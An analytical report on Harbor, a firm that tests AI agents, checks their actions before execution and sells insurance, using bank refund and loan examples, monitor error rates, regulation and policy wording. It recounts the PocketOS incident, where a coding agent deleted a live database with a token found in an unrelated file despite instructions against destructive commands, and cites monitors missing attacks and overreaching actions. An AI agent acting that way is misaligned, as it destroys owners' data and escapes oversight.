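Mistakes in a test have a similar effect. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers in the marking key, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents were markedly more accurate on those 26 than on the full set. If the public data in Harbor's database include results from the uncorrected tasks, the agents tested on them will look worse than they are, and a client's agent will look better by comparison.

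None of this research covered a refund agent in use at a bank, but it suggests that an agent's results in use can differ widely from its test results, in either direction. An insurer would need live results from each kind of agent to know how much to adjust its estimates.

### Measuring again after every change

Harbor's practice of remeasuring an agent after every change has some outside support. Rabanser and colleagues recommend retesting agents at regular intervals and note that even a minor change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour.

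Many companies seem to need help with this. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that updating the underlying model improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for judging them, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task. The sample is small, but a bank buying its first agent is unlikely to test more carefully than companies that build AI products.

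Changing the price after each new measurement is hard because test results vary by chance. Suppose the bank makes a change that doesn't affect its agent's error rate, and Harbor runs another 20,000 tests. The true rate is still six errors per 20,000, but the new count could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11, which would change the $18,000 premium to anything from $6,000 to $33,000. With 2 million tests, chance would usually move the price by less than 10%, but a bank that adjusts its agent every week may not want to pay for that many.

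Harbor could avoid the worst of this by changing the price only when the difference is too big to be luck. Santos didn't say how Harbor decides when to change a price, or whether a premium can rise during a policy year. A bank would want to know both before agreeing to a price that changes with the measurements.

An agent's risk can also change when the bank has changed nothing. Fraudsters learn which stories get refunds and share them. Customers send different requests after Christmas than in June. If the model, tools and data stay the same, neither development would trigger a new measurement under the rule Santos describes. Harbor might still notice if the resulting errors are visible in the agent's live records.

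### Can measurement replace claims history?

Santos says Harbor doesn't wait for a claims history because it can measure an agent directly, which nobody can do with a human employee. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a bank can give a copy of its refund agent 20,000 cases overnight without paying any refunds, which it can't do with a clerk. Past claims also quickly become less useful when the technology changes, so losses from last year's agent may be a poor guide to one that now runs on a different model.

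Insurers could cover clerks without testing each one because they had decades of claims from many employers. Those claims included failures that nobody had thought to test for, and showed the final cost of each after any legal proceedings. Harbor's tests can measure only the failures its testers think of, and Harbor has to estimate the cost of lawsuits from sources other than the agent.

The actuary Li thinks agents are hard to price because they leave little record of what they do and don't behave the same way every time. He cites an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, after which it was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why. Harbor has a reasonable answer to both problems. Its pre-execution checks could produce a much fuller record, and repeated tests can show how much an agent's behaviour varies.

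Others who want a market in AI insurance still consider past losses important. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. Its eight-part plan includes collecting data on incidents, as well as pricing and monitoring. One of its historical models is the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists study settled malpractice claims to find out what went wrong.

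The Washington think tank CSIS is more pessimistic about the present. Its paper *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 Geneva Association report, which found that generative AI fails three of the nine criteria insurers commonly use to judge whether a risk is insurable and has trouble meeting five more. That finding covers generative AI as a whole, and a refund agent with a firm payment limit is probably easier to insure than most uses of it.

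Taken literally, Santos is saying only that Harbor can set a price without waiting for a record of past claims. That is right for small, frequent errors, because an insurer can start with the test results, add a generous margin for what they might miss, and keep its limits low. But it can't learn from tests whether its prices were correct. Harbor has not published any comparison of predicted and actual losses, and it is unlikely to have one so soon after its launch.

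Once live results arrive, actuaries have a standard way to combine them with an earlier estimate:

*new estimate = Z × live experience + (1 − Z) × earlier estimate*

*Z* is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as experience builds up. Suppose the tests predicted 36 errors in the first year, but the bank's agent makes 90, including those the controls stop. If the insurer gives a live decision the same weight as a test, *Z* is 120,000 out of 140,000, or about 86%, so after one year the live record counts for much more than the tests. The new estimate is 82 errors a year.

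That holds only while the agent stays the same. A major change lowers *Z* again, because the old record then describes a different agent. So frequent changes not only make Harbor's repeated testing necessary but also slow the build-up of the history needed to check whether its prices are right.

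## How are an agent's actions checked before they take effect?

Harbor's software holds each action an agent decides to take, compares it with the company's rules, and then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person. This works best on mistakes that a bank can define in advance with an exact rule. The software cannot check actions that never pass through it, and when it relies on judgement instead of rules, it will also block some good decisions.

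### The $7,200 refund

Santos gave Exame the example of a hypothetical bank that lets its agent issue refunds automatically, under three rules:

- A person must approve any refund above $5,000.
- The customer must have confirmed their identity in the same session.
- An account can't receive more than two refunds in 30 days.

Suppose the agent requests a $7,200 refund. Before the payment tool runs, Harbor's platform checks the request and finds that the amount is above $5,000. It blocks the payment and sends the case to a person, along with the reason. A $3,000 refund to a customer who had confirmed their identity and had no recent refunds would go straight through.

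The request includes the amount, but the platform has to look up the identity check and the earlier refunds. It should get both from the bank's records rather than from the agent, since a model can generate a false statement that a customer confirmed their identity. Connecting the platform to those records may be a large part of the work of installing it.

The records can also change between the check and the payment, for example if a clerk refunds the same customer. The 2026 study *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* separates changes that make an action wrong from changes that don't matter, because blocking every action after any change would be too strict.

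Santos checks at this moment because some payments are almost immediate. Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, completes a transfer in seconds. A bank that discovers a wrong transfer the next morning has to try to get the money back from whoever received it.

Harbor says its models make the comparison in less than 100 milliseconds. Nobody outside the company appears to have measured this, but the claim is easy to believe for fixed rules. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed simple software checks on AI agents, excluding the time a language model would need, and 99% of the runs finished within about 0.4 milliseconds. Looking up an account's history would add to that. The 100 milliseconds can't include human review, so a customer whose refund request is sent to a reviewer might wait minutes or hours.

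A bank also has to decide what happens when the check fails. The experimental check in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the action whenever the checker crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer. At a bank, this would stop all refunds during an outage, while allowing actions by default would let them all through unchecked. Santos didn't say which setting Harbor uses. Blocking seems right for large payments, but a bank might accept the risk of letting a $20 refund through unchecked.

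### When no rule applies

If the bank has no rule for a situation, Harbor says it compares the decision with how that agent and similar ones usually behave. The case can go to a person if the amount is far above the normal range, the agent has never taken that action, or there are signs of manipulation. That person decides the case and writes a new rule, so the company's rules come from real decisions, as Santos puts it.

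Suppose the agent normally refunds between $20 and $400, and it now tries to refund $4,500. This breaks none of the three rules, but the amount is unusual enough for Harbor to refer it to a reviewer. The reviewer finds that the bank charged a mortgage fee twice and approves the refund. The new rule might let the agent refund any duplicate mortgage fee up to $5,000, as long as the bank's ledger shows both charges.

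Fewer cases should need a person as the rules build up. But if the reviewer makes a mistake and writes a rule based on it, the agent can repeat the mistake automatically. Santos didn't mention any precautions against this, but a bank would be wise to have a second person approve each new rule and to test it on old cases first.

Another weakness of comparing an agent with its own past is that an agent that regularly makes the same mistake will look normal. A new agent has no past, which is presumably one reason Harbor also compares agents with similar ones.

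The date-format fault described earlier would be hard to catch this way, because each of the 2,000 wrong refunds, at $1,500, could satisfy all three of Santos's rules. Only the total would be unusual. If the bank normally pays 200 refunds a day, it could add a rule that pauses the agent at 300. In a sudden surge, about 100 wrong refunds would get through before the pause, costing $150,000 instead of $3 million. If the fault added only 20 refunds a day, the agent would never reach the limit.

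### Fixed rules and a model's judgement

A fixed rule is ordinary code, so it gives the same result for the same input, and an auditor can read it. If the records are accurate, the $5,000 rule will catch every refund above $5,000, but it won't catch a $300 refund to the wrong customer.

A second AI model might catch that refund by reading the conversation and noticing that the customer was asking about a different purchase. But the second model can misread the conversation too, and if the agent runs on the same model, the two may well make the same mistakes.

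Some systems combine the approaches by using a model to write the rules. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, describes one system that extracts rules from a company's policy documents and another that turns a request for a safeguard into code. A person can then correct a bad rule before it affects customers, which is much harder with a model that makes a new judgement each time.

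Anthropic has described the check in Claude Code, its agent for programmers, in unusual detail. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that fixed rules first allow actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file. A second model judges most of the rest. It quickly decides whether to allow or block the action, and reasons at length only if it decides to block.

The second model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. A bank could copy that part of the design but not the trust in the user, because a programmer is entitled to give Claude Code instructions, whereas a bank's customer can't authorise their own refund.

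A model that checks an agent's actions can flag harmless ones and miss dangerous ones. *StepGuard* (2026), which trained such a model, analysed 575 of its errors and found 307 false alarms and 268 misses. About 44% of the false alarms were harmless uses of sensitive tools. The misses had more varied causes, and the paper suggests that better reasoning across several steps would help catch actions that are dangerous only in combination. A refund agent uses a sensitive tool all day, so a bank would probably have to adjust a general-purpose check a good deal before using it.

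### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a bank's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are wrong, and the check stops 90% of the wrong decisions and 1% of the good ones. It catches 9 errors and misses one, but it also stops about 100 good decisions. People therefore receive about 109 cases a day, of which only 9, or about one in twelve, are real errors.

At ten minutes each, 109 cases take about 18 hours, which is more than two people's working day. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour, the bank spends $545 a day. That is cheap if the average error costs $1,500, since catching all nine saves $13,500. If the average error costs $50, the bank saves only $450 and would be better off without the check, so it makes sense to check large payments more strictly than small ones. (Cases that a rule deliberately sends to people, such as refunds above $5,000, come on top of the 109.)

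A more cautious check raises more false alarms but misses fewer actions that go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and misses on 52 real actions that overreached. The quick answer alone stopped 8.5% of the good actions and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the longer reasoning cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Because that 17% comes from only 52 actions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

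Here is what those rates would mean for the bank's 10,000 decisions:

| Check | Errors caught | Good decisions stopped | Cases sent to people per day | Real errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 1% | 109 | 9 |
| Anthropic, quick answer only | 93.4% | 8.5% | 858 | 9 |
| Anthropic, with longer reasoning | 83% | 0.4% | 48 | 8 |

Anthropic's agents were writing software, so the rates would differ for an agent that handles refunds. But the comparison is relevant to Harbor because a model usually needs more than 100 milliseconds to reason at length. Any judgement that Harbor's models make within that time is probably closer to Anthropic's quick answer. Harbor could still run a slower check on the cases it stops, before it passes them to a person.

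Other published results vary widely. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites formal monitors (software that tests an agent's recorded steps against precise rules) that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code's check missed 12% of attacks by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and 7% of them after Anthropic strengthened the check.

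The same check did much worse in a separate stress test of 128 scenarios, which varied in how much an action would affect and how risky it was. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the research, reports that the check missed 81% of the overreaching actions and stopped 19.8% of the acceptable ones. This is partly because Claude Code's fixed rules let some actions through without the second model judging them. But the check also missed about 70% of the overreaching actions of the kind that the model does judge.

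A single product's miss rates ranged from 7% to 81%, so a seller's accuracy figure means little unless the buyer knows which cases it was measured on. A bank could test Harbor's check on its own past decisions, including known mistakes, before letting the check block anything.

### The people who review the cases

The 9 errors in the example will cost the bank money unless the reviewers recognise them. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's actions, and each received one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

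Anthropic sells the automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a bank employee does. Harbor's reviewers would also have an easier job, because they would see only the cases the platform had stopped, with a reason attached, and one in twelve would be a real error. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so people seem to pay more attention when the decision looks important.

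Still, if the bank's reviewers recognised only half of the errors they received, the whole process would stop 45% of errors, not 90%. An insurer that based its price on the 90% figure would charge too little. Harbor could measure the reviewers' accuracy by occasionally giving them a case with a known answer, as Anthropic's study did.

Some designs let the agent try again before involving a person. The checks in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) can return corrective feedback, and they alert a person only if the agent runs out of attempts. Claude Code also lets its agent look for a safer approach, and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This saves a lot of human time in programming, where there is often another way to do the job. Sending a $7,200 refund straight to a person, as Santos describes, is the better choice because the customer is either owed the money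 or not.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies, according to AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working on a routine task in a test environment.

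The agent had a problem with its login details and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. It used an access token, which works like a password for software, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. The deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the backups stored in the same volume, and the most recent backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings.

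Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main events. Railway delayed deletions by 48 hours when a person requested them on its website, but carried them out immediately when software did. However, Crane wrote that Railway didn't offer tokens with narrower powers, while Abdelwahab says it did but hadn't made the option obvious.

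Railway later recovered the data, as Crane confirmed on 27 April in a post that Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes. PocketOS still lost several days of normal business.

The loss came nine seconds after the request, so an alert afterwards could only have told Crane what had happened. The agent had also been given written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Crane calls such instructions "advisory, not enforcing", because they are more text for the model to process. A pre-execution check runs in separate software and can block the action whatever the model produces.

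A check could have stopped the PocketOS agent's deletion only if the request had to pass through it. Checking every command the agent ran, and requiring a person to approve any deletion of stored data, would have been enough. Checking only the tools PocketOS meant the agent to use might have missed the request, because the agent sent it directly to Railway with a token meant for something else. An agent can therefore be on Harbor's list of a company's agents and still take unchecked actions.

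It is easier to check everything a refund agent does than everything a coding agent does, because a coding agent can often run almost any command on a computer. If the bank gives its refund agent only a few tools and checks every use of them, no action the agent can take goes unchecked.

PocketOS could also have avoided the loss without judging the agent's action. A token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and a 48-hour delay would have left time to reverse it. Railway has since added that delay for deletions requested by software. A bank could similarly hold large refunds for a day, but not transfers that have to arrive in seconds.

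### Companies that sell only the controls

Harbor has plenty of competition for this half of its business. Runlayer and Capsule Security both sell controls for AI agents without insurance.

Runlayer gives employees approved ways to connect AI tools to company data, and shows the security team what each agent is doing. It raised $30 million in June 2026, three times Harbor's seed funding (Lazarus, 2026, *Vinod Khosla wanted ‘every available dollar’ of Runlayer’s funding round*). One customer had discovered that an agent stuck in a loop had used up a year's AI computing budget in a weekend, which a simple spending limit would have prevented. A large American bank uses Runlayer to monitor the AI activity of more than 100,000 employees.

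Capsule Security is closer to Harbor's real-time check. It uses small language models to judge an agent's actions in context and can block them before they finish, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior*. It has also released a free program that adds a check before an agent uses a tool. Archestra.AI, a London start-up, makes open-source software for connecting agents to sensitive data. It told Tech.eu that it had four Fortune 500 clients (*Archestra.AI raises $10M to unlock next-gen agentic use case*, 2026). Okta, Wiz and Palo Alto Networks, which are much larger security companies, are also building controls for agents.

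Many of the banks that Harbor approaches may already have a control system, or be able to add one from an existing supplier. Some companies use more than one, such as Gusto, a payroll company that uses both Runlayer and Claude Code's automatic check. But a bank may not want to connect a second platform to its customer records just to get insurance. Harbor hasn't said whether it would insure an agent that runs behind another company's controls. Doing so would let it sell to banks that don't need its software, but it would have to measure how well those controls work before setting a price.

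## What do regulators ask of a company that lets agents act?

Regulators generally want a company to know which AI systems it runs, test them, keep monitoring them and put competent people in charge. Little of this is yet binding for AI agents. According to Insurance Journal, Harbor says it has mapped its 45-risk framework to official texts including the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, SR 26-2 and the EU AI Act. But the NIST framework is voluntary, SR 26-2 excludes AI agents, and the EU's rules on credit decisions don't apply until December 2027.

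### The NIST framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and any organisation can use it.

The framework has four parts. Under "Govern", a company assigns responsibility for its AI systems and keeps an inventory of them. Under "Map", it records what each system is for, whom it could harm and how people will oversee it. "Measure" covers testing before launch and regularly afterwards. "Manage" covers what the company does about the results, including monitoring, handling incidents and switching a system off.

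Harbor's product fits this outline well, but so would most serious products for managing AI risk. The framework also sets no maximum acceptable risk, so a bank could follow all of it and still run an agent that wrongly refuses one loan applicant in fifty, provided the bank had measured the risk and decided to accept it.

### SR 26-2 leaves out agents

SR 26-2 is guidance on the statistical models that American banks use, for example to predict which borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve issued it on 17 April 2026 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). It replaced both SR 11-7, which had been the main guidance on the subject since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

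The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes good practice as keeping an inventory of models, normally validating each one before its first use, comparing its predictions with what happened, and documenting the work. People with enough expertise and independence should challenge the results. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

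A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". A US bank therefore can't use a mapping to SR 26-2 to learn what its regulators expect of an agent. The mapping may still be useful, because large banks have spent 15 years building model-checking departments around the older guidance, and those departments may approve an agent more easily if the evidence comes in a familiar form.

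In a credit approval, the guidance covers the model that calculates an applicant's chance of default, but the exclusion leaves out the agent that reads the application, looks up the score and makes the decision. A fixed rule, such as a limit on loan size, doesn't count as a model either.

Harbor's risk measurement might count as a model, since it produces statistical estimates. If a large bank relied on those estimates to decide how much freedom to give an agent, it would be good practice for the bank to validate the measurement like any other model from a supplier. Harbor would then have to show the bank its methods and data.

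### What American examiners look at

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026, three weeks after Harbor's launch, by issuing a framework for its bank examiners. The framework is about "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new name for AI, and deals mainly with generative AI and agents. It applies to national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks, according to Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026).

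The OCC framework creates no new requirements, but examiners may refer to it when they inspect a bank. It ties the strictness of controls to the harm a system could do, however advanced the system is. A simple agent that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Payment agents and real-time credit decisions are among the uses that may get closer attention, as Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) explains.

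Much of the OCC framework resembles what Harbor sells. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) says a bank might keep an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, supplier, permissions and monitoring, and might state an agent's limits in testable terms. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC also recognises that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary or its model or prompts change. Santos made nearly the same argument when he launched Harbor.

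A mapping to this framework would be much more useful to a national bank than one to SR 26-2. Harbor's October announcement came too early to include the framework.

Examiners were already asking about agents before November. In June, they asked banks to map their use of AI in areas such as lending and to show whether they had "kill switches", according to a Reuters report in CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. By October, they were asking how banks limit, approve and audit what agents do, Reuters reported in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, but the questions closely match the framework the OCC later published.

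### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law in every member state. It applies to the providers that develop AI systems and the deployers that use them, including companies outside the EU if their systems' output is used inside it. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems.

High-risk systems include those that assess an individual's creditworthiness or set a credit score. They are considered high-risk because they affect people's access to housing and other essentials and may perpetuate discrimination, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. Systems for detecting financial fraud are exempt.

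A system that assesses creditworthiness is high-risk whatever else it does, according to the law firm William Fry's analysis of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A bank therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules by building credit assessment into a general customer-service agent. But the credit category covers only individuals, so an agent that lends to companies falls outside it. The refund agent in the earlier examples also falls outside it.

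The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system must do:

- Follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative.
- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Monitor the system, report serious incidents, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
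- Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell people when the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules EU financial law already sets for them. Before using a credit system, they must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every loan, but EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing credit.

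Testing and technical documentation are mainly the provider's job. A bank that builds its own credit agent is the provider and takes on those duties too. It can also become the provider by buying an ordinary customer-service agent and using it to approve personal loans. The original developer must then help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Developers have a reason to put that in their terms, so a bank should check them before giving a purchased agent a new job.

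These high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit and the other uses on the same list, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. As of December 2026, a European bank with a credit agent doesn't yet have to meet them.

A system already in use by the new date will stay exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. An agent may not stay exempt for long, because banks and their suppliers often change models and tools, though it isn't clear which changes would count as significant. Harbor's record of every change could help a bank or a regulator establish whether an agent is still exempt.

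Harbor is also trying to win customers in Latin America, but none of these texts governs how a Brazilian bank lends in Brazil. Brazil's data protection law gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions, including those about their credit profile. Harbor named no Latin American rules in its announcement.

### Approving a personal loan

Suppose a large American bank and its subsidiary in Spain want to use the same agent to decide personal loan applications. The agent handles 2,000 a day. It gets a score from the bank's existing credit model, then approves the loan, refuses it or passes the case to a person. The table lists the main evidence the bank would need, including evidence required by other laws, and what Harbor's records could contribute.

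| Evidence | Where the expectation comes from | What Harbor's records could supply |
|---|---|---|
| A list of agents with their owners, suppliers and permissions | NIST framework, OCC examiners | Most of it, from the inventory |
| Validation of the credit-scoring model | SR 26-2 | Little, since Harbor measures the agent |
| Tests of the agent before launch and after changes | NIST framework, OCC examiners, EU AI Act (provider) | Much of it, from the measurement record |
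| Comparison of results for different groups of applicants | NIST framework, anti-discrimination law | Only if Harbor measures this |
| Competent reviewers with authority to intervene | NIST framework, OCC examiners, EU AI Act | What reviewers decided, but not whether they were competent |
| Records of the agent's decisions | OCC examiners, EU AI Act | Only part, from a log of blocked actions |
| Assessment of effects on fundamental rights | EU AI Act | Some of the underlying data |
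| Notice to applicants that the bank uses AI | EU AI Act | Nothing |
| Specific reasons for each refusal | US credit law | Nothing, unless the log captures the real reasons |
| A tested way to stop the agent and carry on without it | NIST framework, OCC examiners | Proof that blocking works, but not a fallback plan |

The log of blocked actions covers only some of the decisions a regulator may ask about. If Harbor's check blocks 40 of the day's 2,000 decisions, the log omits the other 1,960. OCC examiners may look for records good enough to reconstruct significant actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. Harbor's software checks every decision, so it could record them all, and a bank should make sure that it does. US law generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer credit applications for 25 months, much longer than the AI Act's six-month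 minimum for logs.

Discrimination is hard to catch by checking decisions one at a time. The agent might approve 60% of younger applicants but only 45% of older ones with similar finances, even though each refusal complies with the bank's written rules. The pattern appears only when somebody compares the groups. A check designed to prevent bad payments might also miss refusals, because they pay out no money. To help detect bias, the European Union's 2026 amendments let deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, under strict conditions.

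An American lender that refuses a loan must be able to give the applicant the specific main reasons. A language model can easily write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision. It would be safer to let the credit model and fixed criteria decide, and use the agent to collect documents and explain the result.

If a person had to approve every application, reviewing 2,000 a day at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 full-time reviewers. If the agent referred only 5% of them to a person, the 100 reviews would take about 17 hours. The OCC warns that high-volume approvals can undermine oversight, so careful review of fewer cases may satisfy an examiner better than cursory approval of all 2,000.

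IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence that someone oversees an agent includes a named reviewer, the conditions that trigger a review, and a record of what happened. It says an organisational chart doesn't prove oversight. Harbor could supply the triggers and the record, but the bank has to find the reviewer.

Records can also count against the bank. Suppose the log shows that a control blocked 300 attempts by the agent to approve loans above its limit. That is good evidence that the control works, but also that the bank knew about the problem, and an examiner will want to know why nobody fixed it.

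### What a mapping doesn't prove

A mapping cross-references the risks Harbor assesses with the relevant parts of an official text. It can save a compliance team a lot of reading, but it isn't evidence that Harbor's tests are accurate or that a particular bank complies.

Harbor's mapping isn't an official approval. NIST doesn't certify companies under its framework, and SR 26-2 has no approval process. The AI Act does require a formal assessment of each high-risk system, but for credit systems the provider normally carries it out itself. The mapping can't replace that assessment, and parts of the mapping may need to change as the delayed standards arrive.

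Buying software or insurance doesn't transfer the bank's legal duties to the seller. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC holds a bank accountable even for AI that its suppliers obtained from other companies. An insurer might compensate applicants the agent wrongly refused, but the bank would still have to correct the decisions and fix or withdraw the agent.

### Can a bank insure against fines?

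Insurance often can't pay a regulator's fine, although this depends on the country and the type of fine. A policy may still pay the cost of defending an investigation.

In the United States, whether insurance can cover a regulator's penalty depends largely on state law. Courts often refuse to let insurance cover penalties meant to punish, especially for deliberate wrongdoing. FDIC rules also bar banks from buying insurance that would pay civil penalties banking regulators impose on the banks' directors or employees. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority forbids the firms it regulates from insuring against its fines.

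The EU leaves it to national law whether companies can insure against regulatory fines. Lawyers in Germany and France generally regard such fines as uninsurable, while a few European countries may be more permissive. Courts have not had to decide the question for the AI Act's credit rules, because those rules don't apply yet. The Act requires penalties to be "dissuasive", which gives a court a good reason to reject cover.

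Even where a company can legally insure against fines, its cover may be too small. A deployer that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a bank with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, several times the $50 million limit of the largest stand-alone AI policies.

Insurance policies often cover fines "where insurable by law". A bank should ask which country's law determines whether a fine is insurable, because the cover could be worthless where the bank is most likely to be fined.

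## What does the insurance cover, and who pays?

According to Santos, Harbor's policy covers six kinds of failure by an AI agent, and insurers he hasn't named would pay the claims. Harbor has not published the policy. The exact wording matters because a bank could receive $2 million or nothing for 2,000 wrong refunds, depending on how a policy defines an event.

### Six kinds of failure

Santos gave Exame these six categories. The examples are hypothetical.

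- Wrong or invented answers, as when an agent tells a customer that a savings account pays 5% interest and it pays 3%.
- Incorrect or unauthorised actions, such as paying the wrong supplier.
- Bias and discrimination, such as refusing older loan applicants more often than younger ones with similar finances.
- Breaches of contracts and service levels, such as missing a deadline that the bank has promised to meet.
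- Data leaks, such as sending one customer's statement to another.
- Intellectual property infringement and defamation, such as telling a supplier, wrongly, that its customer is bankrupt.

Breach of service levels is the least obvious of these. Suppose a bank promises a retailer that it will settle refund disputes within two days and pay $100 for each late one. The bank's agent puts 3,000 disputes in the wrong queue, where nobody sees them for a week. The bank owes the retailer $300,000, even though the agent hasn't sent money to the wrong person or given a customer false information.

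The bank could owe the same amount even if the agent made no mistakes. If Harbor's check stopped 3,000 good decisions and the reviewers fell behind, the disputes would be just as late. A policy that covers the agent's failures might not pay for a failure of the check.

One failure can also fit two categories. An agent that promises a customer 5% and then opens the account at 5% has given a wrong answer and taken an incorrect action. The overlap matters only if the categories have different limits. If the policy paid up to $500,000 for wrong answers and $2 million for incorrect actions, the bank and the insurer could disagree over as much as $1.5 million.

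### Four kinds of cost

The policy can pay for the company's own losses, its liability to others, its defence in regulatory proceedings and its response to an incident. If a bank's agent emailed 5,000 statements to the wrong customers, the bank could face all four costs. It would hire investigators and notify the customers, compensate anyone who lost money, and pay lawyers if a regulator opened a case. It might also waive a month's fees to keep the customers, but an insurer might regard that as the bank's own choice and refuse to pay.

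Santos said the policy pays according to the cover each client buys, so a bank that insured itself only against data leaks could still have to pay its own lawyers. He mentioned cover for the cost of defending a regulatory case, but not for any resulting fine.

Cover for the company's own losses is the part that ordinary policies most often lack. It is easy to apply to a wrong refund, because the amount paid out is clear, but harder to apply to a bad loan. Suppose an agent wrongly approves 500 loans of $10,000 each, and over three years 60 of the borrowers default and repay nothing. The bank has lost $600,000. If 15 out of 500 sound borrowers would have defaulted anyway, the agent's mistake accounts for only $450,000, and the interest from the other 440 borrowers reduces that further. Most of the defaults would also come after a one-year policy had ended.

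An insurer could avoid these arguments by excluding credit losses, as banks' crime policies commonly do. That would leave a large gap in coverage, since credit approval is one of the decisions Santos says banks want to delegate.

### One event or 2,000

In the date-format fault described earlier, an agent paid 2,000 refunds of $1,500 each that it should have refused, and the bank lost $3 million. Suppose the bank's policy has a deductible of $10,000 per event and a limit of $2 million.

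If the policy treats all the refunds as one event, the loss after the deductible is $2.99 million, and the insurer pays its $2 million limit. If it treats each refund as a separate event, the insurer pays nothing, because each refund is smaller than the deductible.

A policy could also group losses by day. If the agent paid 200 of the refunds on each of ten days, each day's loss would be $300,000, or $290,000 after the deductible, for a total of $2.9 million. The insurer would pay all of that if the $2 million limit applied to each event, but only $2 million if it applied to the whole year.

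| How the policy counts the refunds | Insurer pays | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| One event | $2 million | $1 million |
| One event per day, with a $2 million limit for the year | $2 million | $1 million |
| One event per day, with a $2 million limit for each event | $2.9 million | $100,000 |
| 2,000 events | Nothing | $3 million |

Many liability policies combine losses that come from the same or a related cause. The date-format fault would fit such a rule, because a single change to a supplier's system caused every wrong refund. Harbor's records could help the bank prove the common cause if they include the date that the agent read in each case.

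It is less clear whether the errors count as one event when an agent misreads 2,000 unusual requests in different ways. The bank could argue that the model was the common cause, and the insurer could argue that each customer's request was different. An insurer wouldn't want to define a common cause too broadly, because if an agent's general tendency to make mistakes counted as one, all its errors in a year would be one event and the bank would pay the deductible only once.

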